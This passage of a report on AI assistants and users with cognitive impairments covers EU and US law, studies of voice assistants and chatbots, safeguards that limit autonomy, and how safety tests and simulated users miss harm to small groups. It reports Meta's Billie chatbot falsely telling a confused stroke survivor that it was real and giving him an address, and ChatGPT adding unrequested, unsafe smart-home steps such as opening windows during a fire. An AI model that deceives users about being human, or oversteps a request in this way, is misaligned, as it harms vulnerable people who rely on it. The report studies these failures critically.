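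Satisfaction surveys wouldn't show whether companion chatbots serve or exploit users with cognitive impairments. Bue would probably have given Billie excellent ratings for most of their conversation. He told the chatbot it was sweet and that he wasn't going to die before they met. A useful study would have to follow the rest of these users' lives, including whether they see other people more or less, what they spend and whether they understand who or what is answering them.

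The transcript, the reporter's trial and Vanniall's test are evidence of what chatbots wrote. Markey's letter and Mahari's comments are warnings that justify research, but they don't measure how often companion chatbots harm impaired adults. The benefits are just as poorly measured, so it would be premature to keep these users away from companion chatbots altogether. An adult with an intellectual disability may want a flirtatious chatbot for the same reasons as anyone else, and banning it only for people with a diagnosis would be the kind of restriction that disability law has been trying to end. Stopping chatbots from claiming to be human involves no such tradeoff, because a companion can be affectionate and still truthfully say that it is an AI.

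### What the EU's ban requires

The EU's AI Act deals with exploitation directly, and it protects adults. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines became available that August, up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority has to establish five things:

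1. A company or other body put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system exploited a vulnerability.
3. The vulnerability was due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
4. The objective or the effect was to distort someone's behavior materially.
5. The distortion caused significant harm to that person or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

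The third element covers most of the people this report is about. The Act uses the definition of disability in EU accessibility law, which includes long-term mental and intellectual impairments and doesn't require a formal diagnosis. A short bout of confusion after an operation might not count as a disability, though the person could still be covered because of their age.

Because the fourth element refers to "the objective, or the effect", an authority doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to distort the user's behavior. This makes the ban more useful for preference training than a law requiring intent, since a developer can produce a manipulative assistant unintentionally. Ordinary persuasion is still legal. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans help with interpretation but don't bind courts. Under the guidelines, a system is likely to be engaging in lawful persuasion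 if it operates transparently, supports free and informed consent and complies with other laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone, as Arthur Cox explains. These factors come from the guidelines' discussion of the neighboring ban, Article 5(1)(a), but the two provisions describe harm in nearly the same words. A user who buys one overpriced blanket has probably not suffered significant harm, but one who loses a month's rent might have, particularly if it happens repeatedly.

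Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, if they lead to significant harm. It protects everyone, so an authority doesn't have to prove a disability. The law firm Wiggin reports that the guidelines' examples of what it could prohibit include chatbots that impersonate others and chatbots that exploit individual vulnerabilities so that people do dangerous things. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the two bans share the purpose of preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. A similar concern underlies the legal models of undue influence.

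### Applying the test to Bue

The Act didn't apply to a conversation in New Jersey. But suppose the same exchange had taken place in an EU country in March 2025, between the same chatbot and a man in the same condition.

The first and third elements look straightforward. Meta offered the chatbot to the public, and Bue was 76 and had lived with the effects of a stroke for almost eight years. He told the chatbot about the stroke and his confusion, so Meta would struggle to argue that the conversation gave no sign of a vulnerability.

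An authority would also have a good argument on distortion. Bue asked the one question whose true answer would have let him decide sensibly, and the chatbot gave him a false answer and then an address. Meta could reply that the chat carried an AI label and a warning, which count toward transparency. But a label in small type seems inadequate when a confused man asks directly and the chatbot contradicts it.

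It is much harder to say whether the chatbot *exploited* Bue's disability. On a narrow reading, a system exploits a vulnerability only if it responds to it, for example by pressing harder once a user mentions memory loss. This reading favors the company, because Billie flirted with Bue from the start and later with a healthy reporter. On a broader reading, a system exploits a vulnerability if its tactics work because of it. The chatbot kept escalating after Bue said he was confused, and he believed its claim to be real, which many people would have laughed at. The broad reading seems closer to the purpose of the ban, but it could cover almost any misleading product, since these work better on people who find it hard to check them, and the ban was meant to be narrower than that.

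A company could also dispute the harm requirement. Bue's death is obviously significant harm, but he died from a fall, and people also fall on the way to real appointments. Under the Act's preamble, nobody may presume an intention to distort behavior if the distortion came from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee. A company would no doubt argue that a dark parking lot was such a factor. An authority could answer that it only has to show that harm was reasonably likely, and that sending a confused man alone to an invented address in a large city is dangerous even if he doesn't fall.

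So an authority would have a serious case under Article 5(1)(b), though exploitation would be the weakest part of it. It would probably have an easier case under Article 5(1)(a), where it could rely on the deception itself. It couldn't have fined anyone for conduct in March 2025, because the penalties took effect five months later. The Act also doesn't provide for compensation, so the family would have had to seek it under another law.

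### Consumer law and chatbot laws

European consumer law has protected vulnerable people for longer. The test under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is normally a practice's effect on the average consumer. It becomes the effect on the average member of a vulnerable group if the business can reasonably foresee that the practice will distort only that group's decisions. The group must be clearly identifiable and vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The directive covers only commercial decisions, and Bue bought nothing. However, the European Commission's guidance counts a decision to keep using a service as commercial, so the directive could apply to a chatbot designed to prolong conversations.

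The US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices, takes a similar approach to deception. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Meta offered Billie to everyone, so this test wouldn't obviously help someone like Bue.

American companion-chatbot laws rely mainly on disclosure. Horwitz reports that New York requires chatbots to tell people at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they aren't human, and that Maine also has a disclosure law. Maine's law applies when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person. California's SB 243 requires a notice when a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person in this way, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Several of its stronger protections,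 including regular reminders and limits on sexual content, apply only to users the company knows are minors.

| Law | In effect since | Are impaired adults covered? | Main weakness for a user like Bue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | February 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Uncertain meaning of "exploits" |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Yes, explicitly | Limited to commercial decisions |
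| Maine | September 2025 | Yes, like other consumers | Judged by a reasonable consumer |
| New York | November 2025 | Yes, like other users | A notice may not be understood or remembered |
| California | January 2026 | Partly | Judged by a reasonable person, with stronger rules only for minors |

None of the three state laws was in effect when Bue died, and he lived in a different state. They might not have saved him even if they had applied. His chat already opened with a notice that AI had generated the messages. The conversation was a thousand words long, so it would have ended before a three-hour reminder appeared unless he had spread it over an afternoon.

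The reasonable-person test also has the same weakness as a pooled rating. If a million people use a chatbot and 99% of them realize that it is software, a reasonable person isn't misled, even though 10,000 people are. People with dementia, brain injuries and intellectual disabilities are likely to be overrepresented among those 10,000. The EU directive at least lets a regulator ask what a typical member of that group would have understood. A narrower rule that applied to everybody would have been most useful to Bue. It would require a chatbot to tell the truth when a user sincerely asks if it is a real person, even in the middle of a story.

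## What daily use shows about benefits and safeguards

People with cognitive impairments mostly use assistants for more ordinary things than Bue's conversation with Billie. In studies that observed or interviewed them, they played music, got reminders to take tablets, looked things up and drafted messages. Much of the evidence comes from conventional voice assistants, such as the original Google Home and older versions of Alexa, which match a spoken command to one of a fixed set of functions. Because these aren't preference-trained chatbots, studies of them can show whether talking to a device helps someone but provide little evidence about the effects of preference training.

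### Voice assistants at home and in groups

The longest record, *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026), follows an Italian-speaking woman with Down syndrome through nine months of ordinary use at home. She had given up on a tablet because of its menus and icons, but she and Alexa exchanged roughly 600 to 850 requests and prompts in a typical month, mostly about music. The share of commands she repeated after a failure fell from about 20% to below 10%.

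Alexa also reminded her by name to do things such as putting on her glasses before going out. She followed 1,280 of 1,350 such reminders, and took her medicine all 270 times Alexa reminded her to. When her carer reminded her, she had taken it about half the time, though that figure is an estimate. Nobody tested what would happen without the reminders, and one keen user can't represent everyone. Still, missed medicine is a serious problem, and spoken reminders are inexpensive to try.

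The same result is a reason for caution. Someone who follows spoken suggestions 95% of the time is well served if a careful person chose them, but a chatbot generates its own suggestions, and some will be wrong.

She came to call the device "my Alexa", greeted it in the morning and said goodnight to it, mostly when she was alone. As she grew more confident, she asked follow-up questions. After hearing what was on television that evening, she might ask why a certain program wasn't listed. Alexa couldn't answer because it handled each request separately. A current chatbot could probably answer such questions easily.

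In *I Can Do It*, Nadeeshani, Johnstone and colleagues (2026) studied 17 adults with intellectual disabilities who used Google and Amazon smart displays in a group setting for eight weeks. The study took place at five sites of an Australian disability organization, and four support workers also took part. The adults used the displays to look things up, entertain themselves and ask about the science and art they were learning. The devices logged only 260 requests, about two per person per week.

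About one in seven of the logged Google requests failed. Mispronunciation caused 16 of the 35 errors, ambiguous questions caused ten, and in nine cases the device stopped listening too soon. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the logs leave out attempts that didn't wake the device. One woman cut her error rate from 39% to 12% by preparing and rehearsing her questions. Participants also helped each other by repeating commands and suggesting another try, but someone living alone wouldn't have that help. Participants who spoke little or not at all continued to struggle. The answers were also often too hard to understand. For example, the explanation of an apple was at a seventh- or eighth-grade reading level.

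Heavy use can be a sign of trouble. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten-week trials of Google Home with 26 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they had been repeating requests that kept failing. In a 20-week study of medication reminders with seven of these pairs, about 38% of user interactions came from misunderstandings. A company that measured success by the number of conversations would have counted all of these interactions as signs of success.

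Carers tended to take over the commands instead of continuing to teach them, though some felt relieved once a function was working. A better assistant would have to handle questions like one user's about a tablet: "Are you sure I have not taken it?" Google Home had no record of the tablet and couldn't explain its reminder. A chatbot could give a fluent explanation, but without a record it would have no more information about the tablet, and a sycophantic one might agree that the person had taken it.

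One small trial, *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026), had a control group. It randomly assigned 30 Australians with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment to 12 weeks with an Alexa display or to usual care with weekly emails. The display gave prompts for two or three goals that each person had chosen with a psychologist, such as taking medicine daily or cooking a favorite recipe.

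Nine of the 15 people with a display met or exceeded their goals, according to them and their care partners. The control group hadn't set goals, so it's unclear how many people would have met theirs anyway. The Alexa group also reported a larger rise in using memory strategies, but the difference barely reached statistical significance and, with around ten comparisons, could easily be chance. The researchers found no difference in mood, everyday functioning or carer burden. Participants rated the system's usability at 56 out of 100, which the researchers call marginally acceptable.

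### ChatGPT and similar tools

Preference-trained chatbots accept almost any wording, and people with dementia have found uses for them that a smart speaker couldn't serve. *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Dementia Resilience Building Activities* (Kot, Engineer and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops and interviews held in 2023 and 2024 with 39 people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild to moderate dementia. Participants tried ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and other tools. They liked having dense medical research put into plain language, and thought the tools could help them write memoirs, prepare questions for a doctor and tell relatives about a diagnosis.

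They also objected to answers that described dementia as a tragedy. Some worried that a tool that makes work easier may tempt people to take on more than they can manage that day. Others worried about what would happen if people knew they used AI. A well-written letter might make a woman look more capable than she is, and she could lose care support that she still needs.

All the participants belonged to online dementia support groups in the United States and had moderate technological literacy, so the study probably missed people who struggle to join a video call. Participants mostly described what they might do with the tools, so the study is better evidence of what people want than of what they gain over months of use.

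They wanted AI to help them deal with other people more than they wanted it as a companion. Arets, Houben and colleagues (2026) built on a similar idea in *Shared Stories, Shared Bonds*. They held workshops where people with mild to moderate dementia used Copilot, an image generator and a music generator together, and studied the social connection that resulted.

People with intellectual disabilities face more basic obstacles. In *Challenges in accessing generative AI for users with cognitive disabilities* (2025), 16 students with cognitive disabilities used ChatGPT for academic tasks. Eleven needed help to phrase their questions, nine said they understood the answers only occasionally, and three could check an answer on their own.

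HumanAI, the project that ran the session in Madrid, reports that the students had already been taught how to ask effective questions. They still didn't ask ChatGPT for simpler language, either because they couldn't or because it didn't occur to them. This weakens the case for relying on users to describe the kind of answer they need.

*Bridging the Digital Divide for Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Verma, Boland and Miesenberger, 2023), an early survey of 15 people with intellectual disabilities and four support staff, reported more positive views of ChatGPT. Participants considered it generally easy to understand and useful for making accessible content. These results and the Madrid results could both be right, because the Madrid students had just attempted to research a topic and judge whether the answers were true, which is harder than asking for help with a poster.

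People may also keep using a tool they can't check. In Johnson, Lewis and colleagues' (2026) *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, 20 people with a range of disabilities discussed generative AI in focus groups. Many distrusted it but used it out of necessity, and checking its answers was extra work. Most of them may have had no cognitive impairment, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who do. Deciding whether to use a tool they distrust is harder for people who can't check its answers at all.

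Researchers have many ideas for better interfaces but little evidence about whether they work. In *Thinking Outside the [Chat]Box* (Francisco, Guasch and Hervás, 2026), 50 computing and design students reworked the chatbot screen for people with intellectual disabilities. They proposed guided questions in place of an empty box, a traffic light showing how reliable an answer is, and a tick box that users must tick to confirm one step before they see the next. People with intellectual disabilities didn't take part in the design, and the researchers describe the benefits as hypothetical. The tick box looks particularly doubtful, because someone who tends to say yes will tick it whether or not they have understood.

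Speech may help people who can't easily type, but voice systems can misunderstand them. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review, includes a test in which five people with dementia enjoyed talking to a robot that frequently failed to understand them. Dove, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Co‐creating CUE‐D*, describe a voice assistant built on large language models that would prompt people with dementia through daily activities. They were still recruiting 20 people to test it.

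### When a vague instruction controls the house

Mistakes matter more when an assistant acts on what someone says. For *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?* (2026), Andrao, Morra and Schiavo showed 14 people with intellectual disabilities eight videos of a smart home and asked what instructions would make the house behave that way. Nine had a moderate intellectual disability, two a mild one, and three borderline intellectual functioning. The researchers judged 56 of the participants' 127 instructions to be usable rules and gave these to ChatGPT-4o, a preference-trained chatbot, along with a list of the devices and a floor plan. They asked it for pseudo-code, an outline of a program.

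Two researchers judged that 37 of the 56 outlines would work. The other 19 contained errors, and six of those were unsafe. One participant had written, "You have to warn if the house is on fire." ChatGPT's outline gave the warning but also unlocked the doors, opened the windows and turned on the ceiling lamps. The researchers point out that opening everything can spread fire and smoke. Another participant wanted the fireplace lit at night and got a similar evacuation routine. A third rule, about waiting while someone is in the bathroom, led to an outline that could have locked a person in.

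ChatGPT couldn't ask what the person meant, because the prompt told it to output only the code "without any further comments". But the fire rule was reasonably clear. The participant asked for a warning, and ChatGPT added the windows. Nobody ran the code in a real house, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether other people's rules would have produced fewer errors.

An assistant that adds unrequested steps is a particular problem for someone who can't read code. The assistant could describe its plan in plain words before switching it on: "If there is smoke, I will sound the alarm. I will also open every window." The user, or anyone helping, could then object to opening the windows. Andrao and colleagues recommend summaries like this, together with the user's confirmation and a carer's review when a device could cause harm. A review seems reasonable for fire alarms and door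 locks, but requiring one for everything else has drawbacks.

### Five safeguards in health tools

Those drawbacks are a main subject of *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 45 people aged 60 or over with a clinical diagnosis of cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly. Carers spoke for the other 14, including all 11 people with severe impairment, so the study has no first-hand accounts from that group. About half of the carers were doctors and the rest were relatives.

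The participants used medical question-answering assistants, health apps, conversational memory exercises and companion chatbots, all aimed at the health and social needs of older people with cognitive impairment. Some relied on large language models, and others combined such models with fixed rules. Meng and colleagues don't name the products, so it is unclear how many were preference-trained. General assistants such as ChatGPT may well work differently.

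In the interviews, people recalled how they had used these tools. Nobody measured missed doses, accidents or bad decisions, so the study can show what living with a safeguard is like but not whether it prevents harm. The researchers say they derived five kinds of safeguard from what people said, but their interview guide already had similar headings, which may have shaped the categories.

**Limiting what the AI says.** When a 67-year-old man asked whether his dizziness was serious, the system said there were many possible causes and advised him to contact a doctor. He trusted it more for not claiming to know, and doctors liked this caution too. But a 65-year-old man complained that his system always referred him to a doctor when he only wanted a general idea. Such caution is much less useful for a question about what to have for lunch than for one about dizziness.

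**Requiring human involvement.** Some systems directed users to consult a relative, sent abnormal readings straight to a carer or blocked changes until the family approved. One man got a message from his app not to decide alone and to show the screen to his daughter. In his account, she read it and told him what to do, so she made the decision. It could have been supported decision-making if they had talked it over.

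**Prompting the user to think.** When a 72-year-old man couldn't find his medicine, the system asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he slowly remembered where it was and got it. But another man said he sometimes stopped wanting to use his app because it kept asking questions after he was tired. A doctor had told one woman that people need to use their brains, but the study didn't test whether these exercises preserve anyone's abilities.

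**Limiting the relationship.** Some chatbots ended long conversations, suggested doing something else or avoided intimate language. A doctor recommended one of these to a man who spent a lot of time chatting with AI, and he joked that "the robot will actually push me away". A woman who felt that the AI was keeping her company might find an interruption upsetting. One doctor feared that chatbots would weaken fragile human relationships, which is a reasonable worry, but the interviews don't confirm it. A time limit probably wouldn't have helped Bue, whose conversation was short, but a rule against romantic language might have.

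**Showing risks.** Systems displayed notices about recording, warned about risky actions and offered privacy settings. Such notices don't help much if people can't interpret them. One woman saw a message saying she should contact her family instead of dealing with something herself. She didn't fully understand it but stopped anyway. A man who learned that his system was recording him became afraid to tell it everything. With a medical assistant, he could leave out a symptom for the same reason.

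Each safeguard may be tolerable alone, but the burden adds up. A 66-year-old woman with mild impairment said that tasks she could once do herself now required many steps and other people's involvement, and that "these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers".

### A face scan to change a reminder

One participant, a 60-year-old man with mild impairment, wanted to change the time of a reminder. He expected to press a button, but the app required his family's confirmation and a second person's face scan. "I tried to change it, but I couldn't," he said.

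Meng and colleagues see this as a restriction that also lets the activity continue safely, but the second claim seems too optimistic. If his wife or son is out all day, the reminder keeps sounding at the wrong time, and he may learn to ignore it, in which case a safeguard against badly timed reminders would leave him without a useful one.

There can be a good reason to check a change to a reminder. If the reminder is for heart tablets and he moves it from eight in the morning to eight at night by mistake, he could miss a dose. But a face scan shows only that a relative is there, not that he understood the change or that the new time is safe. The app could show him both times, ask when he will take his next tablet and let him undo the change. If he agreed, it could also tell a relative afterwards. Even these steps would be too much for a reminder to water the plants.

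He doesn't mention agreeing to the arrangement, although the person's consent is central to both Ireland's co-decision agreements and W3C's draft. An app that requires a relative's approval by default gives that relative a veto no court has granted. Most relatives will use the veto kindly, but one who wants control can use it too. Requiring approval also takes up the time of carers, many of whom already have to operate the technology.

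The balance depends heavily on how often someone makes a mistake. In an invented example, one man gets 5 of every 100 changes wrong and another gets 50 wrong, and a relative always catches the mistakes and approves everything else. The rule delays 19 good changes for each mistake it catches for the first man, and one for the second. The same face scan might therefore be reasonable for the second man but absurd for the first.

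The arithmetic leaves out what even the second man loses when he has to ask permission. It also counts all mistakes equally, although people are entitled to the dignity of risk when little is at stake. Meng and colleagues suggest relaxing the checks for users who consistently show good judgment on less important decisions, and letting them say which decisions they can handle themselves.

### Why complaints fade

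Almost all participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described some conflict between safety and independence. The man who had asked about his dizziness also resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. People with severe impairment almost never made complaints like this.

The safeguards probably suit people with severe impairment to some extent. Someone who can't compare several options may still be able to follow one clear instruction if a carer chooses the option. Without the carer, the person might not be able to use the tool at all. One man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry, but that he could feel his mind slowing and it was now "just right for me".

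For people with severe impairment, the evidence of benefit comes only from carers and doctors, who were also most in favor of human checks. One carer said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told." That could mean she is content, has stopped objecting, or can no longer express an objection.

Meng and colleagues offer several other explanations for the silence. People with more severe impairment used the systems less and for simpler purposes, so they met fewer restrictions. Carers often operated the app: "We basically click for him, and he just follows." Doctors and relatives also screened the AI's suggestions before passing them on. In these cases the person may never have seen the part of the system that a user with mild impairment found annoying.

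When people stop using an assistant themselves, a bad design can look like an improvement. Suppose ten people each make 20 requests a month and complain about 5% of them, for a total of ten complaints. If carers take over for eight of these people and don't complain, the other two make 40 requests and two complaints. Complaints have fallen by 80%, although the system is no better for anyone who still uses it. Asking the carers whether they are satisfied could make the system look even better.

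The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so they compared different people at different stages of impairment. Some of those with severe impairment may have disliked the checks when their impairment was mild, and others may never have minded them.

Meng and colleagues propose that systems adjust their safeguards as a person's abilities change, using signals such as slower replies or frustration. This is better than treating everyone with a diagnosis alike, but the signals are ambiguous. People also type slowly because of aphasia, arthritis or a bad night's sleep, and the safeguards themselves may reasonably frustrate someone, for example a woman who suddenly needs her son's permission because she was tired one day.

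Another possibility is to ask people what they want while they can still say. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of imagined AI agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine pairs, each an older person with memory problems and a family carer. Those with memory problems hoped an agent could ease the load on their carers, and speculated that if it knew them well, it could express their wishes when they no longer could. Healthy participants wanted an agent to know them well if their cognition ever declined, but they resisted having one before then, partly because they feared it would make dementia more likely.

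Such a record would therefore often be missing when someone needed it. It could also go out of date, since the man who now finds limited information just right would once have told the agent never to limit it.

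## How to test assistants for these users

Complaints can fall and satisfaction scores can rise while an assistant gets no better for the people who struggle with it. Developers therefore also test assistants before release, usually by collecting many answers and reporting what percentage are harmful. That percentage can be low even if a small group of users regularly gets harmful answers.

### How an average hides harm to a few

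Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers half the time to 2% of its users, and 1% of the time to everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) If everyone uses it equally often, the overall rate is:

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198

A developer who sees an overall harmful-answer rate of 1.98% may reasonably think the assistant is safe. In 300 random conversations, about six involve affected users, and about three of those contain harmful answers. Other users receive about three more, so the failures don't form an obvious pattern. The sample also has a 5% chance of containing no harmful answers to affected users. In 100 conversations with affected users, the developer would expect about 50 harmful answers.

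The average can improve while the affected users do worse. If their rate rose from 50% to 70% and everyone else's fell from 1% to 0.5%, the overall rate would drop to 1.89%.

Groups this small are common. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. A random sample of 300 users would include, on average, fewer than one person expressing suicidal intent that week. These figures are for mental health, not cognitive impairment, but the sampling problem is the same.

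Most safety tests aren't built to find such groups. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 tests distinguish severe harms from milder ones. They also found that safety tests rarely use research on unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

One recommended method is to multiply how often a model complies with a harmful kind of request by how common that request is in real use. This is a sensible way to estimate total harm, but similar weighting can make a small group look unimportant. In the invented example, affected users have a 50% rate of harmful answers and a 2% share of use, so they contribute 0.50 × 0.02, or 1%, about the same as everyone else combined. Yet an affected user is 50 times as likely as another user to get a harmful answer. Developers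 should publish both the total and the rate for each group.

### When the evaluator knows who is asking

A test can also miss harm if the evaluator judges each answer without knowing who will read it. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much this matters. They recruited professionals with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice. These professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for eight themes, including debt, diet and family care. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as low income, isolation, chronic illness or poor technical skills.

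For each client, the professional described the risks of unsafe advice and filled in 14 details, including income, education, and health or disabilities. The researchers kept the three best profiles at each level for each theme, or 72 in all. Three assistants then answered 48 questions that anyone might ask, without learning anything about the clients. OpenAI's o3 model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The average scores were:

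| Subject and assistant | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

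The same answers scored about two points lower for the most vulnerable clients, falling from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". One of these clients, a delivery driver who earns $18,000 a year, has no savings and owes $3,500 on credit cards, asks what to do with a small inheritance. The assistant advises him to put all of it in a savings account while he thinks, and in the next step to pay off expensive debt. The researchers call the first step damaging because his debt costs more than savings earn. Their criticism seems harsh, since the second step corrects the first, but someone who loses track of a long answer might act on the first step alone.

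The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The judge's instructions allowed it to give scores one point lower than the scoring rules implied when users were highly vulnerable, which could account for about half the drop. No human experts checked the scores.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could close the gap by describing themselves. They added one, three or five personal details to each question, choosing either those professionals considered most relevant to safety or those regular users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. With five details, scores for the most vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The gap shrank by about half or more on financial questions, but only by about a third on health questions.

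Those clients stated five relevant facts clearly in one message, which someone with aphasia or memory loss might not manage. The study is only a proxy for cognitive impairment, since disability was part of one of the 14 details and the researchers report no separate score for it.

### Long conversations and simulated users

Single answers can't show how an assistant behaves as a conversation goes on. *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a test called Cognitive Atrophy Bench. It contains 1,576 human-written counseling conversations and 42,230 replies that five models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave to the clients' messages. Trained clinical reviewers looked for replies that take over the client's thinking, for example by deciding for them or offering a solution before exploring the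 problem.

The resulting score runs from 0 to 1 and averages four parts: patterns that encourage dependence, poorly judged empathy, response style and warning signs of serious risk. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations. All five became more directive during the longer conversations, with the number of directive passages roughly doubling between the first and sixth turns.

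The "cognitive atrophy" score measures only the models' replies, as the researchers acknowledge, and not damage to the user. The clients' messages came from existing transcripts, so they couldn't object to a model's advice or misunderstand it. The score would also need adjusting for users with cognitive impairments. Someone who has trouble planning may need one direct instruction, and a person with aphasia may find a closed question much easier to answer than an open one.

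Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, used 516 psychotherapy cases to build simulated users who can react. For each patient, one model draws a network linking thoughts, feelings, bodily sensations, behavior and outside events. One link might run from fear to trouble concentrating. A second model plays the patient, who doesn't report some of these links until the conversation brings them out. To train the second model, the researchers had the first one reconstruct the network from the conversation alone, and rewarded conversations that led to a closer match with the original network.

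Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients from SimAI and three rival simulators. They rated SimAI highest for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5, but gave it 3.87 for staying in role, below the best rival's 4.47. Li and colleagues then used 42 simulated users to test how three assistants handled delusions and related risks in long conversations. GPT-4o showed the most risk, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5.

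Li and colleagues acknowledge that professionals can find a simulated patient realistic even if real patients behave differently. Their patients also had psychiatric conditions, so the results are at most indirect evidence about people with an intellectual disability or dementia.

Other researchers do simulate cognitive impairment, mainly so that clinicians can practice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, simulated problems with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning and social understanding. Telling a model to act forgetful gives little control over how forgetful it is. The researchers therefore had a model write matched impaired and healthy examples, and calculated the average difference, v, between the patient model's internal states on the two. They then add v as the patient model writes, one word or word fragment at a time:

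new state = old state + z × v

The variable z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so if s is 0.3, the model gets this push on about three fragments in ten. A larger s makes the impairment more severe. In interviews with a simulated therapist, human evaluators rated these patients' authenticity at 3.96 on average, compared with 3.32 for GPT-5 following a direct instruction.

Because a model wrote the examples, the method may reproduce what models associate with impairment instead of how impaired people speak. The value of s also doesn't correspond directly to a clinical score. *DemMA* (2026) describes a dementia simulator that repeats itself, contradicts its own memories and gets confused about time. Its developers found these behaviors underrepresented in earlier simulated patients, so it is a better starting point for testing assistants. But a simulator can more easily sound like someone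 with dementia than misunderstand or forget an answer as a real person would.

Researchers sometimes use simulated users even to test products meant for people with cognitive impairments. In tests of *LETGAMES* (2026), a cognitive training tool, GPT-4o played the patients.

### How poorly models imitate people

Simulated users tend to be easier to serve than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did. Tests that use only simulators like these would rarely include a user who gives up halfway or answers a different question from the one the assistant asked.

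Simulated users match some groups of real users worse than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Dialect isn't an impairment, but this result is a reason to doubt simulations of people whose speech or writing is unusual because of aphasia or an intellectual disability.

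Simulators can also badly mispredict how often people rely on an AI's answers, which matters particularly for users who find answers hard to check. Wang and Hu (2026) studied this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* In the original experiment, people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the answer was about college mathematics and began confidently, people relied on it 90% of the time. Four small open models simulating people did so 0%, 5%, 10% and 95% of the time. In a second version with larger models, the best was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Wang and Hu didn't test leading models, which might do better.

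*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than assuming that people split evenly among the options scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, so models from late 2026 probably score higher. But training models to follow instructions made their predictions worse on questions where people disagreed, and models had particular trouble predicting the answers of specific demographic groups. People with the same diagnosis also differ widely, so a typical answer would be a poor guide to how each of them would respond.

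But some evidence supports testing with simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document. When researchers gave simulators a profile of each person's background and writing style, the simulators' ratings of assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's own. That is good enough to help a developer compare assistants on similar tasks, but nobody has shown that the correlation holds for users with cognitive impairments.

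Simulated users are therefore most useful for finding failures cheaply. If an assistant tells a simulated user to stop taking epilepsy tablets, the developer has a problem to fix, even if the simulated user is unrealistic. But the developer can't tell from a lack of such failures how the assistant would treat real users.

### Which tests include cognitive impairment

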